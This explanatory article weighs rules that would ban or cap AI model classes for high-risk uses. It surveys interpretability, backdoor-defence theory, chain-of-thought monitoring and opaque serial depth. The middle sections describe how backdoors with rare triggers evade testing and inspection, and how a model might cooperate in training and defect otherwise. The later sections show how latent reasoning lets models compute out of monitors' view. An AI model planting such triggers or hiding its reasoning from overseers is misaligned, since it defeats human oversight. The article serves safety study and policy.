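# Requiring restricted model classes for high-risk AI: the case for and against banning architectures that can hide behaviour

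## What it means to restrict the class of model

A restricted-model mandate is a rule that allows only certain kinds of machine-learning model for a given use. It governs how developers build a system, whereas most rules on artificial intelligence govern what the system does, such as how often it errs or whom it puts at a disadvantage. The mandate excludes some designs however well they perform in tests. Supporters argue that these designs can contain behaviour that no feasible test would find, and that nobody should depend on them where a mistake could endanger someone's safety, liberty or livelihood. Critics doubt that a law can separate the designs to ban from those to allow, or that the permitted designs are good enough, and would rather regulate results.

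People make the same argument about the formulas that score people for loans or parole, the software that engineers certify for dangerous machinery, and the large language models behind chatbots. For language models, it became urgent in September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts the report.

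### Model, architecture and class

A lender deciding who gets a loan might use a model, which here means a function that takes facts about an applicant and returns an estimated risk of default. The model could be a points score with five yes-or-no questions, each worth a few whole points. A clerk adds up the points and looks up the total in a table. The model could also be a neural network, which passes the same facts through successive layers of multiplications and additions. It has millions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted when the model is automatically fitted to past cases, a process called training.

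Points scores of this sort are machine-learning models fitted to past data. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents several, including a seven-line score for loan default built on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. An applicant gets two points for an external risk rating of 78 or less and two more if the rating is 70 or less. The score also adds two points if the applicant's accounts have an average age of 60 months or less, and two if 85% or fewer of them were never late. It subtracts two if the applicant has used 37% or less of the available revolving credit. The last two lines deal with how recently a lender checked the applicant's file. Someone with a rating of 68, accounts averaging 48 months, 90% of them never late, half the card limit used and no very recent check scores six, which corresponds to a 74.0% risk of default in the model's table. If the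 same person pays the cards down to a third of the limit, the score drops to four and the risk to 58.6%. The seven lines and the table are the whole model, so the applicant can check the result by hand.

The architecture of a model is the fixed layout of its computation, before training sets its numbers. For the points score the layout is: ask some questions, multiply each answer by its points, add, convert the total into a risk. For the network it is the number of layers, their width, and which of them feeds which. A model class is the set of all functions that a given kind of model can express, whatever numbers training happens to find. Liu and colleagues define theirs exactly:

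risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + w₀)/m))

Here x is the list of yes-or-no answers, written as ones and zeros, and w is the list of points. The constant w₀ shifts the total, and m is a scaling factor that affects only the table at the end. Every entry in w must be a whole number from −5 to 5, and at most k entries may be nonzero. If k is five, no score in the class has more than five lines, so each score fits on an index card. The class is still large, because a hundred candidate questions allow more than seven trillion ways to fill in the points.

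The reason for regulating a class of models is that a regulator who approves a class, such as five-line scores, knows something about every model a lender could submit before anyone has trained one. But a ban on a class also excludes its harmless members. Most neural networks that a lender might train have no harmful hidden behaviour, yet a mandate that excludes networks would exclude them because other networks could have it. A rule about architectures also may not cover the same models as a rule about functions, because two different architectures can express the same function.

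### Reading a model and explaining one

The network is a black box, a term that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies both to functions too complicated for anyone to understand and to functions that their owners keep secret. Her example of secrecy alone is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Judging from its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company released it. A lender could likewise make its five-line score a black box by keeping it secret. Publishing the model would solve the secrecy problem without restricting the class of model, so the case for a mandate has to rest on complexity.

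An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow. Rudin says there is no all-purpose definition of interpretability. A short list of conditions usually makes a model easier to follow when the data are tables of facts about people, but images may need something else. She also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models constrained only to give a higher output when one particular input goes up. This flexibility is sensible in research but awkward in a statute, which has to define which models qualify.

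The lender could instead keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program produces after the network gives its output. Many organisations prefer this option. If the network refuses a loan, the explanation might say that the applicant had too much revolving debt. Such an explanation can match the network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network produced them. Rudin illustrates this with models that predict rearrest, many of which use age and criminal record but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an explanation program could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and so wrongly imply that the model uses race. She adds that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and nobody knows beforehand which cases those are.

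Her broader claim, that explanations must be wrong because a perfectly faithful one would simply be the model, proves less than it seems to, since a summary can omit a great deal and still be true. The objection is strongest for behaviour that appears only in unusual cases, because an explanation program that imitates a model on ordinary applicants gives little information about how the model treats unusual ones. The mandates in this debate therefore require models that people can read, or at least observe as they run, and would not accept an accompanying explanation instead.

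### Three senses of hiding

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hide", which people use for three separate things.

Hidden behaviour most often means logic that nobody can read, even if nobody intended to deceive. Rudin recounts the case of a neural network for reading x-rays whose developers found it relying on the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. The lender's network might rely on something equally irrelevant and still do well on past data. The fault would be encoded in its millions of parameters, but a person could not recognise it by looking at them.

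A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only on a rare input, called the trigger. Suppose a contractor trained the lender's network to approve any application containing one odd combination of entries. Testing would probably miss this. If one random form in a billion contained the combination, a test on a million random forms would have about one chance in a thousand of including it. In a five-line score, the planted rule would have to be one of the five lines, where any reader could ask what it was for. Theorists call some model classes between these extremes defendable, meaning that a defender can reliably flag the trigger when it arrives, without having read the model.

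The remaining sense, reasoning that a model never writes out, arises with language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a single pass through its network for each token. One pass allows only a limited amount of step-by-step work, so for a hard problem the model writes out intermediate results and uses them as input for the next step. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Hashim compares it to the notes a person jots down during a long calculation. It made models much more capable and let developers read some of their reasoning. OpenAI said in 2025 that watching the chain of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour during the training of a new model. The chain of thought is not a full record of the model's internal processing. Monitorability is the extent to which an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of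 thought and its actions.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains why the notes are hard for current models to do without. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, information from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the written tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through text. Other architectures remove that constraint and allow latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", in which the model carries out multi-step reasoning in its internal numbers. One way to do this is opaque recurrence, where the model feeds its internal numbers back through the same layers without writing any text in between.

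A model computes with its chain of thought, so the chain of thought is not a post-hoc explanation. It does not make the model interpretable either, because the network that writes it is still unreadable. A "safe" class of model may protect against one sort of hiding but not another. A language model that has to write down its longer reasoning can still contain a backdoor. A points score has readable logic and makes a planted rule hard to conceal, but it cannot hold a conversation or write software.

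### High-risk uses, and the European list

A mandate also has to specify the uses it covers. A high-risk application is a use in which an error or hidden behaviour can seriously harm people's safety, liberty or livelihood. The EU AI Act makes a similar idea a legal category. Its *Annex III* lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The lender falls under point 5(b), which covers systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

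The list does not distinguish between kinds of model. If both of the lender's candidates count as AI systems under the Act, they are high-risk for the same reason and on the same terms. A general-purpose language model is not on the list as such, but it is covered when somebody intends it for a listed use, such as filtering job applications. Article 6 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as it stood before the 2026 amendments, also makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already requires outside assessment under EU product-safety law. The same article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

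The duties attached to the category do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, sets their starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble gives delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems as the reasons. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties cover a system already on the market when they begin only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that installs its network in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could therefore keep using it outside the high-risk rules.

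The amended law does distinguish kinds of technology in one annex, which the European Parliament and Council added. The annex lists codes that outside bodies use to declare which high-risk systems they are competent to assess. There are separate codes for expert systems, machine learning on structured data and generative AI. The codes govern who may assess a system, not which systems may be sold. They also would not separate the lender's two candidates, since a points score fitted to loan records and a neural network fitted to the same records are both machine learning on structured data.

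### Forms that a rule can take

The strictest form is an outright ban, which prohibits certain model classes for a particular use or allows only those on a list. Under such a rule, the lender could not use a neural network for credit decisions, even if it predicted default better than any available alternative.

A conditional ban, which Rudin put forward for discussion, applies only where an interpretable model performs as well. The lender could then keep its network if no interpretable model matched it. The rule has to specify who must search for an interpretable model and how thorough the search must be.

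A numerical cap replaces the yes-or-no judgement about a class with a measurement. It could limit a points score to ten lines, or a decision tree (a branching series of questions) to 1,000 leaves, the endpoints where the tree gives its answers. For language models, the leading candidate is opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent computing steps that a model can take without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bounds were 4,490 for the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, 8,754 for the 12-billion model and 11,662 for the 27-billion one. They do not propose a legal limit, but if a regulator set one at 10,000, the 12-billion model would certainly pass. The 27-billion model's upper bound would exceed the limit, but its true depth might not. Determining that depth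 would mean finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, which is probably intractable. A workable cap would therefore have to require developers to prove that their models are under it.

A duty to disclose would not ban any models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should track and report a version of the same measure. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their version has a practical advantage for regulation because an assessor can determine it before training begins, using only the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model. They present it as an imperfect proxy for how much unwritten reasoning a model can do. It does not account for ordinary later training that might make the written reasoning harder to follow.

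The mildest restriction on the choice of model is an outcome rule, which sets what a model must be shown to do or not do, however it is built. Bans and caps on classes are architecture rules, which govern how a model is built. An outcome rule can still be severe in other respects. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments prohibit AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The prohibition covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems where the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, providers may continue to develop the technical capability to generate images. For the lender, an outcome rule might set a maximum error rate, or a maximum gap in error rates between groups of applicants, and a network that stayed within the limits would be lawful.

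### The argument in five premises

The case for a mandate comes down to five premises.

1. Some model classes can hide behaviour from every test that is feasible in practice. To deny this is to hold that enough testing and inspection would find whatever matters in a model of any kind.
2. Other classes cannot hide behaviour, or can hide much less. Denying it means that every useful model has room for concealment, and that a restriction moves the problem elsewhere.
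3. The safer classes do the job at tolerable cost. The denial is that they would turn away good borrowers, miss tumours or fall far behind in capability, and that this harm exceeds the harm from hidden behaviour.
4. A rule can define the class, and an authority can police it. Someone who denies this expects any definition to miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, or expects that nobody could check compliance.
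5. Such a rule beats an outcome rule. A person can accept the other four premises and deny this one, on the view that testing, monitoring and liability protect people better than a ban on designs, even with their gaps.

The premises support a mandate only if their terms keep the same meaning throughout. If a short points score predicts loan defaults as well as a neural network does, that is evidence for premise 3 in lending, but not for language models that write software. Likewise, a proof that models in some class cannot conceal a trigger does not show that anyone can understand how those models work.

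The premises a rule depends on vary with its form. An outright ban depends on all five. A conditional ban depends less on premise 3, because it does not apply where no readable model performs as well, though developers must still spend effort searching for one. A duty to disclose hardly depends on premise 3 at all, and premise 5 hardly matters because the duty is not an alternative to an outcome rule. It still depends on part of premise 4, since developers cannot report a quantity that nobody has defined.

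## Which model classes can hide behaviour from inspection

Suppose the lender's application form has 64 yes-or-no questions, and the contractor's trigger is one particular pattern of answers to all of them. A tester who fills in a form at random has a 2^−64 chance of hitting the pattern, or about one in 18 quintillion. A computer that tried a billion random forms every second for a year would have about one chance in 600 of finding it, and every question added to the pattern would halve that chance.

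The lender also has the network's full description, so an inspector could search that instead, but this can fail too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some simple learned models can carry a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect, even with full access to the parameters and training data. A simple structure is therefore not enough to make a model class safe.

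*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of flagging the trigger when it arrives. For the lender, this would be a check that runs on every application and passes suspicious ones to a person. The paper, written at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, examines which model classes make such a check possible.

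### The game between attacker and defender

They define a defendable class by means of a game, in which every function answers yes or no.

1. The attacker, who already knows the defender's method, chooses how often each possible input occurs and picks an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from those inputs fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f at the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
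4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender gets the full description of the function, can draw more random inputs and see the function's answers to them, and must then accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. The defender never sees the two functions together, because comparing their answers to the input would show which pair it was given. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

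A restricted-model mandate would help because f* must come from the same class as f. If any network is allowed, a contractor can add an exception for one pattern of answers, but a five-line score leaves very few ways to change one applicant's result without changing many others.

The trigger is random, even though a real attacker would choose it, because Christiano and colleagues show that defence would otherwise be impossible even for trivial classes. One such class contains the functions that return yes for exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the original function f could return yes at the trigger and the altered function f* could return yes at some other random input. The attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single yes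 in a random place and an input for which it returns no, so no method could tell the two cases apart. The setup rules this out by drawing the trigger after the attacker commits to f and before the attacker picks f*.

Because of this concession, the theorems cover a contractor who takes a finished model, picks 64 answers at random and adds an exception for them, but not one who designs the model and the trigger together.

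### A defender with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, the class of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. The cut-off can be set to approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

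The lender's points scores also have a small VC dimension. With a hundred candidate questions, there are fewer than 2^49 ways to choose up to five questions, their points and a cut-off for refusal. Producing every combination of decisions for 49 applicants would take 2^49 different functions, so the VC dimension is at most 48.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, in a class of VC dimension d, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that some attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger. If a backdoor changes one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender can win at least 99.9% of the time with the five-line scores. In a class with a VC dimension of ten million, the attacker can reduce the defender to guessing. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension that high, because it grows with the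 number of parameters.

In the winning method, the defender assumes that the function is reliable in general but may be wrong on the suspicious input. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer to the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, the sample has 200,000 inputs, and the chance that it contains an altered one is at most one in five. With a sample of that size, the prediction method is wrong on at most about d in 200,000 inputs, or 0.024% for the five-line scores. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions contradict the function's actual answer.

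This works because an attacker confined to a small class can hide a rare exception only in an unusual function, and the defender compares that function with more normal ones that behave almost identically. But the prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem as it stands gives no practical defence.

### A defender with limited time

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if an efficient method wins the game whenever ε is small enough.

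Every class that is efficiently learnable can also be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples of its answers, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender runs the same majority vote with this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method.

A model class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Defence is trivial because an attacker cannot find a second function that nearly matches the first, but no efficient algorithm can learn random functions. The example is artificial, and the proof assumes that every program can consult a shared random function. They do not know of a natural class with this property.

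Their negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If two cryptographic assumptions hold, circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, which means that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even with the whole circuit to examine. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers take both assumptions seriously, and in 2021 a team built such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions.

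Under the same assumptions, neural networks of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable either. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to convert any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time, so anyone who could efficiently defend networks could also efficiently defend circuits by converting them first.

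This result is the best formal support for the first premise, that some model classes can hide behaviour from every feasible test, but it proves only that the class contains some models that do so. A deliberate attacker with full control over the finished function builds those models. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

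The kind of access an attacker has also matters. Some attackers can plant a backdoor only through the labels on corrupted training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection against a defender who has the full model and as many labelled examples, including triggers, as the attacker used. The defender can learn the trigger rule by running the same training that installed it. Getting the examples is difficult, however, since a lender may not see a trigger until someone exploits it. Still, the risk from a network depends partly on who could alter its parameters directly, and a rule about model classes does not address that.

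### A decision tree with 1,000 leaves

Decision trees of polynomial size are efficiently defendable when every combination of answers is equally likely, and the method is simple enough to do by hand. The depth of a leaf, one of the tree's endpoints, is the number of different questions on the path to it. Each question halves the remaining inputs, so a leaf at depth 20 receives about one input in a million (1 in 2^20).

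Suppose the original tree and the altered tree have at most 1,000 leaves each and disagree on at most 2^−40 of inputs, about one in a trillion. On the trigger, the original tree reaches a leaf at depth a, the altered tree reaches a leaf at depth b, and the two leaves give opposite answers. The trees therefore disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Reaching both requires particular results on at most a + b tests, so at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs do so. This fraction cannot exceed 2^−40, so a + b must be at least 40.

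The attacker had to choose the original tree before the random draw fixed the trigger, so the trigger is a random input to that tree. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves deeper than 20, and each receives at most 2^−21 of inputs, so the chance that the trigger reached one of them is below 0.05%. Otherwise, a is at most 20, so b is at least 20.

The defender flags any input that ends at depth 20 or more. This rule misses the trigger less than 0.05% of the time and flags at most 1,000 × 2^−20 of clean inputs, or about 0.1%.

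Christiano and colleagues use a general form of this rule in their proof. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender flags an input when 2^−depth is at most δ/s, and the method works with confidence 1 − δ if ε is below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and δ at about 0.1%, the defender flags inputs at depth 20 or more, and ε must be below 2^−40, as in the example.

This guarantee depends on the cap on leaves. With 100,000 leaves and the same ε, the bound on false alarms rises to 9.5%, and with a million leaves it reaches 95%, which is useless. To get the guarantee, a regulator would have to set a maximum number of leaves as well as require decision trees.

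The defender can run the check without understanding the tree. The check follows one path and counts the questions, which takes about as long as using the tree normally. An alarm does not prove tampering, because a tree that nobody has tampered with can also have deep leaves, so somebody would still have to look at the flagged application.

The assumption about inputs is much harder to satisfy, because answers on real application forms are not uniformly random. In the lender's points score, anyone who answers yes to having an external risk rating of 70 or less must also answer yes to 78 or less. Even if the answers were independent, they would rarely split evenly. If 95% of applicants answer no to each of 20 independent questions, 36% reach the leaf for twenty noes, and a rule that flagged depth 20 would stop them all. A defender who knew the true frequencies could measure how rare each leaf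 is, but lenders seldom know them exactly, and they change over time. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other models that divide inputs into regions, perhaps even when inputs are not uniformly random, but they prove the theorem only for inputs that are.

The paper calls a check of this kind mechanistic because it uses the way the model computed its answer. Extending the idea to richer model classes may be difficult. The paper includes a Boolean formula with a backdoor that would get past the most obvious equivalent check, which looks for unusual patterns at individual gates. It leaves open whether formulas as a class are efficiently defendable.

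### Faults that no attacker planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for a problem with no outside attacker. An advanced AI system might learn to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training, and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

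The analogy breaks down because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a trigger that develops in training results from the architecture and the training data. This undermines the majority-vote defence, which relearns the function from examples. If learning produced the fault, relearning might reproduce it, and the votes would then agree with the faulty model. A mechanistic check would not have this weakness, but researchers have very few of them. However, a developer has the model's complete training record, which the defender in the game does not, and the paper suggests that this information might be enough to detect the trigger.

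Ordinary mistakes fit the theorems' assumptions even less well. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" did so on many images, not a tiny fraction of them, and no correct original model differed from it on only a few inputs. The theorems do not protect against a model that is often and visibly wrong, so a class can be fully defendable even if every model in it makes bad lending decisions.

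### Questions an inspector can answer quickly

The depth check has to wait for a suspicious application to arrive. An inspector who wants to examine a model before the lender uses it has to ask questions about it, and some classes make those questions much easier to answer. Barceló and colleagues compare classes by the computing time that four such questions require, each of them about how a model treats a particular case:

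- What is the smallest number of answers that an applicant would have to change to reverse the decision?
- Does a given set of facts settle the decision, whatever the other answers are?
- What is the smallest set of facts that settles it?
- If some answers are fixed, how many of the possible ways to complete the form lead to approval?

The question about completions is the most useful for finding a backdoor. Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy. The inspector sets the bankruptcy answer to "yes" and counts the approvals among the 2^63 ways to fill in the rest of the form. If there is exactly one, the inspector has found an exception that random testing would almost certainly have missed. For a decision tree, a program can do this count quickly by adding up the counts from the leaves upwards. For a neural network, the count belongs to a family of problems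 that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve.

The table combines these results with those in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which studies ensembles, groups of models that vote on each decision. "Quick" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that none does unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.

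| Question | One decision tree | One linear model | Neural network | Small fixed number of trees | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Quick | Quick | Hard | Quick | Hard with two |
| Whether given facts settle it | Quick | Quick | Hard | Quick | Hard with two |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | Hard | Quick | Hard | Hard | Hard with five |
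| Number of completions approved | Quick | Hard | Hard | Quick | Hard with one |

A linear model, such as the lender's points score, adds up weighted answers and compares the total with a cut-off. An inspector can easily find the fewest changes that reverse a decision by starting with the answers that support it most. Counting completions is hard in general but quick if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in the points score. A five-line score has at most 32 combinations of answers, so an inspector can list them all.

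Networks do worse than trees on every question except the smallest set of facts. That question is hard for both, though the problem for networks belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. These results broadly agree with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret. They don't rank trees against linear models, because each is easier on one question and harder on another. A regulator choosing model classes on this basis would first have to decide which questions inspectors need to ask.

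The results on ensembles matter because many popular methods, including random forests and XGBoost, combine a large number of trees. Bassan and colleagues show that if the number of trees can grow, all the questions are hard even when every tree is tiny. Limiting the number of trees helps, but the time their methods take still grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give up to a billion combinations, while ten give up to 10^30. A mandate that allowed "decision trees" without limiting how many could be combined would therefore admit models for which no inspector could answer these questions efficiently. Linear models lose their advantage sooner, since some questions that are quick to answer for one linear model become hard when two vote together.

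The evidence for limiting network depth is weaker. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the fewest changes to an input that would alter the network's output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the parameters have limited precision and an unproven conjecture holds. But this problem is already hard, in the ordinary sense, for networks with only a few layers, so a shallow network would not be easy to inspect.

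These are all worst-case results about how computing time grows. A question that is hard for a class of models can be easy for a particular model in it, and programs that check logical formulas can answer some of these questions for real tree ensembles. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and most researchers connect the term with what people can understand. If a linear model with 10,000 weights refuses a loan, a computer might quickly find the smallest change to the application that would reverse the refusal, but no loan officer could follow the model.

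Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, complicate the ranking further. They look for a set of facts that settles a decision with a chosen probability rather than with certainty, and they require that no smaller set of those facts reaches that probability. Finding such a set for a single decision is hard even for a decision tree, because fixing one more fact can lower the probability of the actual decision. Suppose a tree refuses only applicants who have defaulted before and have no guarantor, and that all four combinations are equally common. For an approved applicant with a past default and a guarantor, the chance of approval is 75% with no facts fixed, 50% with only the default fixed, and 100% with both fixed. A program that discards facts one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains unnecessary facts.

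Averaged over all applicants, an extra fact never makes the decisions harder to predict, so discarding facts one at a time works. Bassan and colleagues prove that the averaged version of the question can be solved quickly for decision trees if the answers are independent, and for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the average covers only a fixed dataset. This helps explain a network's typical behaviour, but it would not expose the contractor's backdoor. If the dataset contains no application with the 64-answer pattern, the method gives the same result for the honest network and the backdoored one.

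## How architecture decides what a language model can work out unseen

How much an overseer can learn from a language model's chain of thought depends partly on how much computation the model can do between tokens. The architecture sets an upper limit on that computation, so a restricted-model mandate could target something fairly definite.

### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the internal numbers produced by the layer below, using only that layer's numbers for the current and earlier tokens. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 40 computed. Information therefore moves only upwards through the layers until the model picks a token, which is fed into the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

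Suppose someone asks a model with 60 layers to take a number, square it, keep the last four digits, add the next number on a list, and repeat this 500 times. Each round needs the result of the previous one. Even on the generous assumption that a single layer can do a whole round, one pass through the model can complete at most 60 rounds. The model then has to write down the current result so that the next pass can start from there. The 500 rounds take at least nine passes, so at least eight intermediate results appear in the text.

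A token also carries very little information, since choosing one out of 131,072 conveys only 17 bits. If the network holds 8,192 internal numbers for each token, at 16 bits each, they total 131,072 bits, but the bottom layer of the next pass receives none of them directly.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A large network can do many computations in parallel in one pass, and it can recall a memorised answer without working anything out. It can also write text that misrepresents its reasoning.

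### Loops, and reasoning without text

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model of 3.5 billion parameters that can go deeper without more layers. It has eight. The first two turn the text into internal numbers, the next four form a block that runs repeatedly on its own output, and the last two turn the result into a token. With 32 runs of the block, each token goes through this many layers' worth of work:

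2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132

The block starts from random numbers and receives the output of the first two layers again on every run, so it can keep refining its result without losing the original text. A developer can change the number of runs after training. Geiping and colleagues also used 64 runs, which makes 260 steps per token from the same eight layers.

A looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, runs its whole stack of layers several times before writing each token. This is a limited form of opaque recurrence, because the loop ends when the model chooses a token, and the next pass starts from the text. If a problem takes 500 consecutive rounds of work and each layer can do one round, a 60-layer model that runs its stack once per token has to write eight intermediate results before the answer. With four runs per token, it could do 240 rounds before writing and would need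 to write only two. With nine runs, it could do 540 rounds and write only the answer.

Full latent reasoning removes the token from the cycle. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the internal numbers from its top layer directly back into the bottom layer as its next input. In the example, all 131,072 bits would pass to the next step instead of 17. The chain of hidden steps can grow as long as the developer lets the model run, whereas a looped transformer has to return to text after a set number of loops. A latent-reasoning model might also produce text as it goes, but it would not need that text to continue reasoning.

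### Measuring the longest unwritten run

Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of dependent steps that bypasses readable text, provides a single measure for comparing all these designs. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research specify how to count it.

One way to measure how long a calculation a model can do unseen is to represent the model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two 32-bit values and produces one. The depth is the length of the longest path that avoids the points where information passes through readable text. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the measure uses the one in which this path is shortest. The circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates, because otherwise an enormous lookup table could replace a long calculation and make almost anything look shallow. It must also behave like the original model apart from small rounding differences,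 so a shallower model that only matches the original's test scores doesn't count.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives a rough formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is how many internal numbers the model has per token, context is how many tokens it is handling, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because one gate can add only two numbers, but many gates can work at once. A circuit can therefore add numbers in pairs, halving how many are left each round, and sum 8,192 numbers in 13 rounds.

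An invented transformer with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the context adds only 60. The length of the chain of thought makes no further difference, because the count restarts at every written token. The table applies the formula to variations on this model.

| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
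|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| Whole stack run twice per token | 10,320 |
| Whole stack run 32 times per token | 165,120 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among open-source models that reason in text, and its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They also found that depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have made models reason for longer by having them write more, which leaves the depth unchanged. The bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3 use a slightly different scale, because the two groups allow different circuits. Any legal cap on depth would therefore need to define which circuits are allowed in the calculation.

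It would also have to say what counts as readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people can read a chain of thought because the model first learned to predict human writing, and so tends to use words in their usual senses. Sheffield and colleagues turn this into three conditions:

- The model must have started from training on material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
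- Its reasoning must use only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose.
- Nobody may have altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data.

A model that develops a private vocabulary fails the second condition, as does one that blends several tokens into a mixture and feeds the mixture back. The third condition excludes systems whose text is a code for the hidden state. For example, a developer could train one program to turn internal numbers into long blocks of English and another to turn the English back into numbers. The system would appear to reason in text, but Redwood Research counts the whole run as opaque.

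The definition depends on what a model computes, so a recurrent model is not necessarily deep. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally carries a hidden state from each token to the next, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel with only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer. A rule that banned "recurrence" would exclude both Mamba and Coconut, although they permit very different amounts of hidden serial reasoning.

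### What depth leaves out

An assessor can calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training, so the number cannot reflect how well the model later learns to use its layers. It stays the same even if a developer trains the model to do several steps in one pass instead of writing them out. Redwood Research therefore recommends tracking monitorability separately from what a model can do without writing out its steps.

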